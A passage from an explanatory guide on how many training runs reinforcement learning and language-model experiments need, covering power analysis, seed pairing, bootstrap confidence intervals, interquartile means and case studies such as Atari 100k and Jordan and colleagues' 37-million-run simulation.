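Putting the average of three runs in the main table gives readers a better estimate without sending them to an appendix. Hsu and colleagues do this and also list the three runs separately. On average, their method scores higher than all fourteen competitors on all five sets of questions, or 70 comparisons in total. One of the three runs narrowly loses one of those comparisons, which readers couldn't see from the average alone.

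Hsu and colleagues ran their significance tests, which compare answers question by question, on only one of their three runs. They chose the run with the middle score, which is also the version they use in practice. This is more cautious than choosing the best run, but the tests only measure differences across questions for that one trained model. For two competing methods that search for a good text instead of learning to write one, they compared the score from each method's best seed with the average of their own three runs, which favors the competitors.

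Ablations often get fewer runs than the main result. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs for every trained method in their main table. In their seven-row ablation table, the two rows carried over from the main table are averages, and the other five are single runs. Removing either of the method's two main components lowered benchmark scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while the full method's standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 to 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller differences are within seed noise, and rely instead on every difference being in the same direction. That is some evidence, but the three benchmark scores in each row come from the same trained model, so an unlucky run could lower all of them together.

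### Repeated tests and repeated training

"Multiple seeds" or "five runs" can refer to either training or testing, and the two are easy to confuse. In the main GRAFT table, the ± figure on each score is the standard deviation over five rounds of testing one trained model, though readers of older papers might take it for the spread between training runs. The benchmarks contain 872 problems, and the model answers each one eight times per round, so every row is based on about 35,000 answers from a single model.

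Jang and colleagues report the variation across training runs in their appendix. For GRPO on the model SmolLM3, the average score varied by ±0.49 points over repeated tests and by ±1.48 over three training runs. A reader who mistook the first figure for the second would think the result was three times as stable as it was. On the paper's other two models, GRPO's scores varied less over training runs than over tests, partly because each training run's score is an average of five tests, which removes much of the test noise. Three runs also give only a very rough estimate of the spread.

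*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that benchmark scores for reasoning models are sensitive to the random seed at test time. On a competition with 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points, so a single round of testing can easily mislead. The clearest papers distinguish repeated testing from repeated training. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which appears to use supervised training on examples instead of reinforcement learning, trains models of two sizes with three training seeds each and tests each resulting model with three evaluation seeds. It also states that this check measures something different from its main results, which come from one primary model.

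*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* reports three training runs per method. The researchers gave each final model one complete evaluation and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the three scores. They did not pool answers from different models, which would have made the sample look much larger than three.

Even when researchers repeat training, they may repeat only part of the process. In that study, all the reinforcement learning runs started from the same model, which had gone through one round of supervised training. The three runs in *MLToolBench* also shared a starting model and varied only the order of the tasks and the sampling of answers. Hsu and colleagues deliberately varied only how the training questions were grouped and ordered, though the sampling of answers also differed from run to run. The results might have varied more if the earlier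 supervised stage had gone differently, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

An interrupted run can also be mistaken for several. Some runs in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* stopped and resumed, which left several log files for one training run. The paper explicitly counts these files as one run.

### The reasons researchers give

The most common reason for doing so few runs is cost. Agarwal and colleagues say that more runs would take too much computation for many projects, and Jordan and colleagues add that stricter methods are also more complicated to carry out. Li and colleagues say they ran most competitors only once because training models on images and text is expensive. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that confirming its largest effect would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming a smaller one about 40. The researchers couldn't afford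 either, so they trained one configuration three times to find out how much its results varied.

Cost explains single runs better in some papers than in others. One full run each of GRAFT and standard GRPO on the first pair of models took 73 GPU-hours, so the two additional runs of each took about 146. Two more runs of each of the other six methods and settings in the same cost table would have taken about 810 GPU-hours, or $1,200 to $2,400 at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Many laboratories could afford that, but the paper also has two more pairs of models and many ablations, and repeating everything would cost several times as much.

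Some teams repeat runs even when each one takes a lot of computing. *Correctness vs Efficiency* ran three of its six settings with three seeds each, for models with both 7 and 32 billion parameters. If each repeat of the larger model used as much computing as an original run, the six extra runs doubled the computing for that model. Hsu and colleagues chose a model with 4 billion parameters partly because it was small enough for them to train three times. Each run took about seven hours on four GPUs.

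Researchers also prefer to spend a limited budget on testing or on more conditions than on repeated training runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that testing a model over many episodes costs less than training it again, so most of its results come from a single model. The main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* cover 22 combinations of method, environment and model size, with one run for each. Using several environments shows whether a result holds in more than one.

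Habit probably plays a part too, though researchers rarely give it as a reason. On Atari 100k, where runs took comparatively little compute, half of the 18 papers still used exactly five runs. A team that uses the same number of runs as earlier papers can expect few objections from reviewers, and it would get less done with the same budget if it trained twenty agents instead.

Finally, some researchers argue that their result doesn't need repeating. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts one seed for some measurements of a trained system, but not for improvements from training. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) relies on the size of the effect. Its researchers trained each version of a tutoring model once, without fixing the seed, and admit that they can't separate small differences between versions from noise. Their main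 finding is that the tutoring collapsed in every test case, and again in 200 new cases. The new cases repeat only the test, not the training. Better evidence is that the researchers separately trained versions with different numbers of adjustable weights, and every one collapsed.

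## How many runs does a reliable comparison need?

Suppose a new training method would score 2 points higher than an old one on average over an unlimited number of runs. A researcher who trains each method a few times may miss that difference because scores vary from run to run. The same variation could make two equally good methods look different. Statisticians use a power analysis to calculate how many runs would make both mistakes acceptably rare.

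### The standard formula

The number of training runs needed for each method is approximately

n ≈ 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²/Δ².

Δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, assumed to be the same for both methods. The significance level α is the accepted probability of declaring a difference between two equally good methods, usually 5%. β is the accepted probability of missing a real difference of size Δ, and 1 − β is the power of the test, usually 80%. The z values are points on the standard normal distribution. With the usual choices, z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96, because 2.5% of the distribution lies above 1.96 and 2.5% below −1.96, and z₁₋β is 0.84, because 80% of the distribution lies below 0.84.

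The formula follows from the standard error of an average, which is σ/√n for n runs. The variances of independent averages add up, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s = σ√(2/n). If the methods are equally good, the measured difference falls outside ±1.96s only 5% of the time, so the researcher declares a difference only beyond that threshold. If the true difference is Δ, the measured differences scatter around Δ with the same standard error, and 80% of them pass the threshold when Δ is 0.84s above it. Then Δ = 2.80s = 2.80σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula, which is about 15.7σ²/Δ² at 5% significance and 80% power.

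### Detecting a gain of two points

If σ is 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98 runs of each method. If σ is 0.8 points, it takes about 3.

| True difference | σ = 0.8 points | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 63 | 392 |
| 2 points | 3 | 16 | 98 |
| 5 points | fewer than 3 | 3 | 16 |

The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low. The formula treats σ as known, but researchers normally estimate it from the same few runs, and a t-test compensates by raising the threshold. For example, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96 for an interval around the average of ten runs. In a comparison of two methods, the correction adds about one run per method, so the 3 in the middle row becomes 4. With only three runs, the power would be a little over 60%.

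Most teams could afford an experiment with 4 runs of each method, but not one with 98. At the same rental prices as before, 4 runs of each method for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Correctness vs Efficiency* would cost $7,000 to $15,000, and 98 runs of each $180,000 to $360,000.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, applies the formula to language models with a σ of about 5 points and gets 16 runs for a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The number of runs is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in reinforcement learning papers, including many of his own, would not meet this standard. That may be too pessimistic for methods with a smaller σ, but readers can't check σ when a paper has only one run per method.

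The number of runs also depends on the square of σ, so making training less variable can save a lot of computing. In one of Verma's comparisons, a version of the model stored in 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between runs as the 16-bit version, so the same claim needed about 7 runs instead of 56. However, an improvement measured on the 4-bit model may not carry over to the 16-bit one.

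### Estimating σ

A researcher who has trained each method once has no estimate of σ. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions as a substitute, though both are easy to get from a single run.

The usual way to choose the number of runs is to do a pilot study. Colas and colleagues work through an example with two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant in a t-test (p = 0.1). But if the true difference was the measured 1,382 points, a study of this size had a 51% chance of missing it. They calculated that ten runs of each variant would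 reduce that chance to 19%. When they did ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

Their calculation is one-sided, so it counts only evidence in favour of one variant chosen in advance. The two-sided formula above would give about 12 runs. They also took Δ from the pilot, which is risky because a pilot that overestimates the difference by chance leads to a study that is too small. A safer choice for Δ is the smallest improvement that would matter in practice.

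Small pilot studies also give poor estimates of σ. Colas and colleagues show that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is slightly too low on average and can easily be 40% too low. In their example, an error of that size reduces the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. With seven runs, the study would detect the difference only about half the time.

We can put a range on this error if scores follow a normal distribution. Suppose a pilot of one method gives an estimated σ of 5 points, and the researcher wants to detect a 2-point gain. The table shows how many runs the formula gives at the two ends of a 95% confidence interval for the true σ.

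| Runs in the pilot | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27 to 3,900 |
| 5 | 35 to 810 |
| 20 | 57 to 210 |

A three-run pilot is therefore of little use for planning, though most of the recent papers on language models ran fewer than three runs for every method. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used two control runs with different seeds to estimate the smallest difference it could detect, about 3 points, and made no claims based on smaller differences. This is more careful than not reporting training noise, but two runs provide only one difference from which to estimate the spread.

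Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs in the study itself than the calculation gives. In their own example, the pilot would have been twice as large as the study it was meant to plan. The advice makes more sense when many later experiments use the same environment and similar algorithms, because one good estimate of σ can then serve all of them.

### Using the same seeds for both methods

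Researchers can sometimes reduce the number of runs by training both methods with the same set of seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If a seed produces an unusually difficult starting position, for instance, both agents may score badly, and the bad luck cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, the formula becomes

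n ≈ 2(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)²σ²(1 − ρ)/Δ².

Pairing seeds halves the number of runs needed when the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, but does not reduce it when the correlation is zero. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes the same point about simulations with several learning agents, where pairing helps only if the outcomes are positively correlated.

The correlation between paired runs can be close to zero even when both methods use the same seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without a memory to find a red ball in a small grid world, running each kind 30 times with the same 30 seeds. He calculated that detecting a 5-point difference would take 43 pairs of runs. The standard deviations were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the formula for unrelated runs gives about 45 runs of each kind. Pairing barely reduced the number of runs needed,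 probably because the two networks soon chose different actions and then learned from different experience.

Giving both methods the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same conditions. Patterson and colleagues point out that a larger network uses more random numbers when it is initialised. If the agent and the environment share one random number generator, agents with networks of different sizes will start in different places despite having the same seed. They recommend separate generators for the agent and the environment.

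### With one run per method, how often does the worse one win?

A team may only want to choose the better of two methods, without having to prove that it is better. If it trains each method once, the measured difference has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The worse method gets the higher score with probability

Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve below x. For a true difference of 2 points, this probability is 39% if σ is 5 points and 4% if σ is 0.8.

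So a single run of each method is a reasonable way to choose when σ is small, and not much better than tossing a coin when σ is large. Adding runs improves the odds slowly. With a σ of 5, five runs of each method still give the wrong winner 26% of the time, and it takes 21 runs of each to bring this down to 10%. A reliable significance test would need 98, because it gives a stronger guarantee than the team needs to make a choice. If both methods take the same resources to use, choosing the one with the higher score is sensible even after one run, but publishing the result as evidence that the method is better requires the stronger guarantee.

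The size of the lead is even less reliable than its direction. With a σ of 5 and one run of each method, the gap between the two scores averages almost 6 points, about three times the real difference. This average includes cases where the worse method wins.

### Ten changes that do nothing

Researchers usually try several ideas and report the one that worked best. Suppose a team tests ten changes to a method, none of which has any effect, and gives each change one training run. The ten scores are random draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the highest score is expected to be 1.54σ above the mean. The best of these useless changes would then appear to improve the method by 7.7 points if σ is 5 points, or by 1.2 points if σ is 0.8.

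If the team also trains the unchanged method once, it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring highest among eleven equally good methods, so at least one of the ten useless changes will beat it about 91% of the time.

A researcher can raise an algorithm's reported score just by trying more hyperparameter settings, without making the algorithm any better. Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. With 100 equally good settings and one run of each, the best is expected to score 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A comparison is therefore unfair if the new algorithm gets many settings and the old one gets few, so Patterson and colleagues recommend testing the same number for each.

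Averaging five runs of each change would reduce the expected exaggeration from 1.54σ to 0.69σ, but would take five times as many runs. It takes fewer runs to test every change once and then retrain the winner with new seeds, leaving its original run out of the average. In the example with ten useless changes, the apparent gain would then disappear on average. Patterson and colleagues describe a similar two-stage procedure as a reasonable place to start. The two-stage approach gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, though the noisy first stage may have eliminated a better one.

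### A simulation with 37 million training runs

The formula covers one comparison between two methods, but a benchmark study often ranks many algorithms over a whole suite of tasks. Jordan and colleagues made their 37 million training runs to find out how many runs a reliable ranking needs. They tested eight algorithms (two versions each of actor-critic, Q(λ) and Sarsa(λ), plus PPO and NAC-TD) in fourteen environments, including Mountain Car, Cart-Pole, three pinball tasks and several grid worlds. With about 334,000 runs for each pairing of algorithm and environment, they could treat the measured distribution of scores as the true one.

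They then simulated smaller studies by drawing scores at random from this collection. Each study had 10, 25, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 runs for every combination of algorithm and environment, and they created 1,000 studies of each size. For each study, they combined each algorithm's results across environments into one overall score and calculated a 95% confidence interval around it. Because they knew the true scores, they could check how often the intervals were wrong.

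An overall score depends on how much weight each environment gets. Jordan and colleagues compared equal weights with what they call adversarial weights, which come from a mathematical game where one player chooses an algorithm and the other chooses the weights that make it look worst. Adversarial weights are meant to prevent an algorithm from ranking first only because the weights happen to suit it. The same two options apply to normalisation, which puts scores from different environments on a common scale by dividing them by a reference algorithm's scores.

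#### How wide the intervals were

With 100 runs per combination, the average interval was about 0.15 wide under equal weights and 0.18 under adversarial weights. Overall scores generally lie between 0 and 1, so even 100 runs could not separate algorithms with fairly close scores. Adversarial weights add uncertainty because they depend on the noisy results.

#### How often they were wrong

Jordan and colleagues calculated the intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs and measures how much the result changes. A set of 95% intervals should miss a true score in at most 5% of studies. With few runs, the bootstrap intervals missed more often, because a small sample may not contain any of the unusual runs.

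The paper's main text and a figure caption give different minimum numbers of runs. According to the main text, intervals under equal weights are valid only above 100 runs, and those under adversarial weights are valid above 10. The caption gives 50 runs for equal weights, 10 for fully adversarial weights, and 100 for a mixed scheme that uses adversarial weights only for the environments. The general recommendation of at least 100 runs meets all three of the caption's minimums, but it may be twice what equal weights require. Both minimums for equal weights are far above the five runs common in published work.

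The intervals for adversarial weights are valid with few runs because they are very wide. They overlap so much that they don't identify a best algorithm, so the low minimum number of runs is not an advantage in practice.

#### How many runs it took to find the best algorithm

Jordan and colleagues also counted how many algorithms had intervals that overlapped with the leader's, since any of these could still be the best. They repeated the analysis with three groups of algorithms and with sets of 5, 8 and 14 environments. Algorithms with similar scores took many more runs to separate. Comparing fewer algorithms helped unless the top two were close, and using more environments reduced the uncertainty. They conclude that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of runs per combination. Under adversarial weights, it may take 1,000 or more unless one algorithm is best in every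 environment. They therefore argue for experiments that investigate how an algorithm works, in addition to benchmarks.

Their criterion is strict because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test of the difference would be significant. They also corrected for 112 combinations of algorithm and environment, which widens every interval. We estimate from our formula that, for a single comparison of two methods, these two choices together would require about four times as many runs. That explains part of the gap between their numbers and those in other papers, but it would only raise ten runs to 40. Most of the remaining gap comes from trying to rank algorithms that perform similarly.

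### Why recommendations range from five runs to thousands

| Source | Runs per method | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *CRAX* | About 5 on most tasks | A fairly precise average score |
| Krishnamachari | At least 10, preferably 30 | A general rule of thumb |
| Colas and colleagues | 10 | Detecting a difference of 1,382 points on HalfCheetah |
| Reveron-Fonseca | 3, 11 or 43 | Detecting a gap of 20, 10 or 5 points in a grid world |
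| Patterson and colleagues | 30 | Estimating an average when a few runs fail badly |
| Verma | 16, 44 or 99 | Detecting a gain of 5, 3 or 2 points |
| Jordan and colleagues | Hundreds to thousands | Finding the best of several algorithms on many tasks |

The rows mostly cover different questions, so they contradict each other little. The number of runs needed depends most on the size of the gap between the methods relative to σ. Ten runs are plenty for a gap of 2σ, but a gap of 0.4σ takes about 98. Improvements in a mature field tend to be small, so the number of runs needed can rise even if training gets no noisier.

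The *CRAX* recommendation concerns the precision of an average. In tests with up to 20 runs on eight robot tasks, the average confidence interval shrank by more than half between two runs and three, then nearly halved again between three and five. After that, each additional run helped less. But an interval can still be too wide to separate two methods when extra runs no longer narrow it much. After ten runs, the intervals on three of the tasks were still about six times as wide as those on the two easiest. On two tasks, the interval was wider after 20 runs than after three, because the first three runs happened to agree. *CRAX* used ten runs for its main results.

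Rare failures can make a small study misleading, even if its runs agree closely. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task in which about 5% of runs scored very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, in which case the average looks too high and the spread too small. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for a good estimate of the average. The number of runs needed also depends on the statistical method. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took 30 runs with the bootstrap and as many as 1,000 with a more conservative method that assumes very little about the distribution of scores.

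The bootstrap also has problems with small samples. When Colas and colleagues tested it on HalfCheetah with five runs per group, it gave false positives about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. They recommend it only with 20 runs or more, and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods' results to have different spreads.

The number of runs needed can depend heavily on the choice of score. Reveron-Fonseca needed 11 pairs of runs to detect a 10-point difference in the agents' final success rate. Many papers instead report whether each agent "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed some threshold during training. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 pairs. Testing each saved agent three times would cut this to 46, because most of the variation in that yes-or-no result came from chance during testing. For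 the final success rate, most of the variation came from training, so three tests would cut the number of pairs only from 11 to 9.

Claims about new tasks need more tasks as well as more runs. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that he would need 21 pairs of runs to estimate the gap between his agents to within 5 points on his 64 test maps. For the same precision on maps in general, he would need 178 pairs, because another set of 64 maps might be easier for one kind of agent. Adding maps would be more efficient than adding runs. Rankings on a benchmark suite can also depend on how tasks are weighted, since an algorithm that leads when all games count equally may not lead when the hardest games count more. For Atari 100k, where researchers combine scores from 26 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable comparison needs 50 to 100 runs.

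The number of comparisons also affects how many runs a study needs. If a researcher tests twenty differences at 5% significance and none of them is real, on average one will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For a 2-point difference with a σ of 5, five comparisons raise the number of runs per method from 98 to about 146, and twenty raise it to about 187. A researcher with a limited budget can learn more from one comparison chosen in advance than from a table of twenty. Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing a modified algorithm with its original version instead of with every well-known competitor.

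## What can be concluded from three to ten runs?

Three to ten runs of each method can reveal a large difference on one task or a moderate one across a benchmark suite. They are rarely enough to rank methods with similar scores or to show how often training fails.

With three runs of each method on a single task, a permutation test can never show a significant difference at the 5% level. The test pools the scores and goes through every way of assigning them to the two methods. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to each method, and swapping the two groups always gives the same size of gap. So even if all three runs of one method beat all three runs of the other, the p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%. The lowest possible p-value is 2.9% with four runs of each method and 0.8% with five.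 A t-test can reach significance with three runs, but only because it assumes that scores are normally distributed, which the permutation test does not.

A similar limit applies when two methods share seeds. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a series of tasks, compares methods on the same seven seeds. Its significance test uses all 128 combinations of plus and minus signs for the seven differences between two methods, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 128, or 0.016. In the one comparison that reaches this value, the new method did worse than training from scratch on a measure of transfer between tasks. With five shared seeds, the lowest possible p-value would be 2 in 32, or about 0.06.

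Sharing seeds may not add much precision either. When Agarwal and colleagues trained one Atari algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were barely correlated. They attribute this to GPU arithmetic. The gains in precision in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* come from simulators where a seed reproduces exactly the same random events.

### A hundred runs on each of 26 games

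Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know how much published results on the Atari 100k benchmark would change if researchers repeated their studies. They chose five influential algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR), all of which extend the earlier Rainbow algorithm. They trained each one 100 times on each of the benchmark's 26 games and tested every trained agent on 100 episodes. With a second version of DrQ and 100 extra runs per game for DER, the total came to 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 GPU-days.

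Agarwal and colleagues put all games on one scale, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is an average human's. Papers on this benchmark usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median, or middle value, of the 26 averages. To imitate a small study, the team drew a few runs at random from their 100 and calculated this median. They did this 100,000 times for each study size. The spread of the results shows what different laboratories might have published about the same algorithm.

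The medians varied widely. *RLiable* (Agarwal and Castro, 2021), a summary for Google's research blog, reports that the published medians were too high for CURL, SPR and DrQ and too low for DER. The published scores also ranked OTR above DER, but the larger study suggests that DER may be the better algorithm.

Small studies can also miss real improvements. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for SPR's lead over DrQ went from −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR could have been somewhat worse or much better. SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one.

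The median is also biased, meaning that its expected value depends on the number of runs. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.3 on another, and on a third scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its true median is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3, so averaging the medians from many one-run studies would give about 0.25 instead of 0.3.

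SPR's expected median with 5 runs differed by 0.03 from its expected median with 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over one version of DrQ. The size and direction of this bias vary between algorithms, so comparing a median from 5 runs with one from 20 is risky, even if both teams did everything else correctly.

### Reporting the best score instead of the last

CURL's published score came from 20 runs, more than any of the other four, and was still too high. One reason is that the CURL paper tested each agent ten times during training and reported the highest result. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, which CURL had appeared to beat in the original comparison, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

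Another algorithm, SUNRISE, benefited from a different maximum, taken over hyperparameter settings. The SUNRISE paper tried eight settings, with three runs each, and kept the best one for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a dummy hyperparameter that had no effect and keeping the best of the eight "settings" on each game. This selection accounted for much of SUNRISE's apparent lead over DER.

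Someone who needs one good agent might train several and keep the best, which is a reasonable argument for reporting a maximum. Agarwal and colleagues reply that the algorithm is then "train N agents and keep the best one". A study that reports the best of ten agents has run that algorithm once, and would have to repeat the whole procedure to measure how much its result varies.

### A confidence interval for the whole suite

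Instead of asking for 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend several statistics for studies with three to ten, and provide them in a free software library called rliable. The first is a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. With three runs on each of 26 games, there are 78 scores, and the calculation works as follows:

1. For each game, draw three scores at random from its three runs. The same score can come up more than once.
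2. Combine the drawn scores into one overall score for the algorithm.
3. Repeat this many times (they used 50,000).
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the overall scores.

"Stratified" means that every game keeps its own three places in each draw, so no draw can contain too many easy games.

This works better than a separate interval for each game because good and bad luck on different games partly cancel out. In their tests, intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to be accurate, and for many games even 30 were too few. Intervals for the overall score needed 5 to 10 runs. A study with five runs can therefore support a claim about the average over the suite, but it gives little evidence about any one game.

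The interval accounts for variation between training runs on the same 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random, to estimate how results would change with a different set, the intervals became much wider.

When two intervals overlap, "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends calculating an interval for the difference. On other benchmarks, the overlaps were large enough to cast doubt on published rankings. On six robot control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, all but one of the algorithms examined had been reported to beat at least one of the others, but most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they had reportedly beaten.

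### Calculating an interquartile mean

The overall score in the second step can be any summary. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all scores. Here is an invented example with four games and three runs.

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
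| D | 0.8 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

In order, the twelve scores are 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4, 4.0 and 7.2. We discard the lowest three and the highest three. The remaining six add up to 3.9, so the IQM is 3.9 / 6 = 0.65.

Game D's high scores raise the mean of all twelve scores to 1.4, which is above the algorithm's average on three of the four games. If the best run on game D had scored twice as much, the mean would rise to 2.0 and the IQM would stay at 0.65. The median of the four game averages is 0.7. If every run on game A had scored zero, the median would still be 0.7, while the IQM would fall to 0.6.

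The IQM also varies less from study to study than the median. For SPR, going from 3 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by 0.006. The IQM discards extreme scores, which helps when a few of them are very large, as on Atari, but wastes information when scores are close to normally distributed.

### Looking at more than one number

A performance profile keeps all the scores in a graph that shows, for every threshold, the share of runs that scored above it. In the example, 7 of the 12 runs scored above 0.5 and 3 scored above 1. One unusual run can move the curve by at most a twelfth at any point. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, that algorithm is better by any reasonable summary. But curves often cross. With standard Atari training, Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm called IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human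 score but fewer above lower thresholds. Their ranking therefore depends on how much very high scores count.

The probability of improvement measures how often one algorithm beats another. For each task, it compares every run of the first algorithm with every run of the second and takes the share of wins, counting a tie as half a win. It then averages these shares over tasks. The algorithm in the table scored 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on game B. If another algorithm scored 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the algorithm in the table would win five of the nine comparisons, or 56%.

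On Procgen, a suite of 16 games that tests how well agents handle new levels, some algorithms had only a 50–70% probability of beating the ones they were supposed to improve on, and one had a probability of 40–50%. Agarwal and Castro take this as a sign that some of the reported improvements could be spurious. That may be right, but a real improvement can also have a probability of 60%. In the earlier example of a 2-point gain with a run-to-run standard deviation of 5 points, the better method wins 61% of single-run comparisons, however many runs the researchers make. To support a claim of improvement, the confidence interval for this probability needs to exclude 50%.

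### Why intervals from three runs are too narrow

Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals on DER, for which they had 200 runs per game. They drew 10,000 small studies from these runs, calculated a 95% interval for each, and counted how often it contained the score from all 200 runs. The intervals contained that score about 95% of the time with ten runs, but less often with three.

A bootstrap can only draw scores that the study has observed, so it underestimates the variance of a simple average of n runs by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With three runs, this makes the interval about 18% too narrow. We estimate that on a large suite, a nominal 95% interval from three runs would contain the true average about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for five runs and 94% for ten. Researchers with three runs could compensate by calculating a 98% interval and treating it as a 95% one.

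This check covers one algorithm on one benchmark. Jordan and colleagues used smaller environments and other ways of combining scores, and found that bootstrap intervals could fail even with far more than ten runs.

Agarwal and colleagues accept these limits because most projects don't have the computing budget for 50 to 100 runs per game, and they don't expect cheaper computing to solve the problem for future benchmarks. They chose the IQM as a compromise, since the mean depends too much on a few high scores and the median needs too many runs. They also say that no single summary is enough, and ask researchers to publish the score of every run so that others can calculate their own summaries.

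This position seems sensible for comparing average performance on a suite, since an interval that is 18% too narrow still gives readers much more information than a single number. The interval is less helpful to someone who plans to train one agent and needs to know how badly training could go.

### Failed runs

The IQM can hide failures completely. Suppose the run that scored 0.2 on game B in the table above had collapsed and scored zero. Its score was already among the three lowest, so the IQM would stay at 0.65. Agarwal and colleagues suggest adding a measure that counts low scores, such as the average of the lowest quarter, which would drop from 0.10 to 0.03. Their optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target on average, ignoring anything above it.

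Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that confidence intervals are the wrong tool for describing the risk of a bad run. An interval shows how precisely a study has measured average performance, and it narrows as researchers add runs. After 1,000 runs the estimated average may be almost exact, but individual runs still vary as much as before.

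Researchers trained the algorithms PPO and SAC 100 times each on every one of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO's runs failed, with scores near zero. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that didn't include those failures. An interquartile mean (IQM) for this task alone would discard most of them, because it removes the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. Failures would make up only about a tenth of the remaining runs.

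A small study may include no failed runs. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three runs, 17% with five and 3% with ten. Ten runs are therefore usually enough to detect a common failure, but too few to estimate its frequency precisely.

Tanaka and Mahmood report the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs instead of a standard deviation, and express it as a percentage of the range of possible or observed scores on the task. They used it to compare DQN with Rainbow on five Atari games, training each algorithm 100 times per game for 50 million steps. The table shows averages over the five games for the last 500,000 steps of training.

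| Score, as a percentage of each game's range | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 8 | 61 |
| Median | 21 | 72 |
| 95th percentile | 32 | 82 |
| Distance from 5th to 95th percentile | 24 | 21 |

Rainbow was much better than DQN and almost as variable. Its poor runs generally scored higher than DQN's good ones, so three runs of each, or even one, would almost always have been enough to show which was better on these games. The gap between the medians is about seven times the average standard deviation within a game. But three runs would not have shown that the two algorithms vary by similar amounts, because estimating percentiles takes many more runs than detecting such a large gap.

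The 5th percentile of five runs is essentially the worst of the five. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure is less suitable when each run is very expensive, as with large language models. For small studies, they recommend plotting the learning curve of every run instead of an average with a shaded band. This has no downside with five or ten runs, and it lets readers see a failed run immediately.

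### Adding runs only where the result is undecided

Researchers usually choose the number of runs in advance and use the same number for every comparison. This wastes runs on obvious differences and leaves too few for close ones. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) describe a method that starts with a few runs and adds more only if needed. In their main experiments, they trained each algorithm five times and did a permutation test. If the test found no difference, they trained each algorithm five more times and tested again, up to 30 runs per algorithm.

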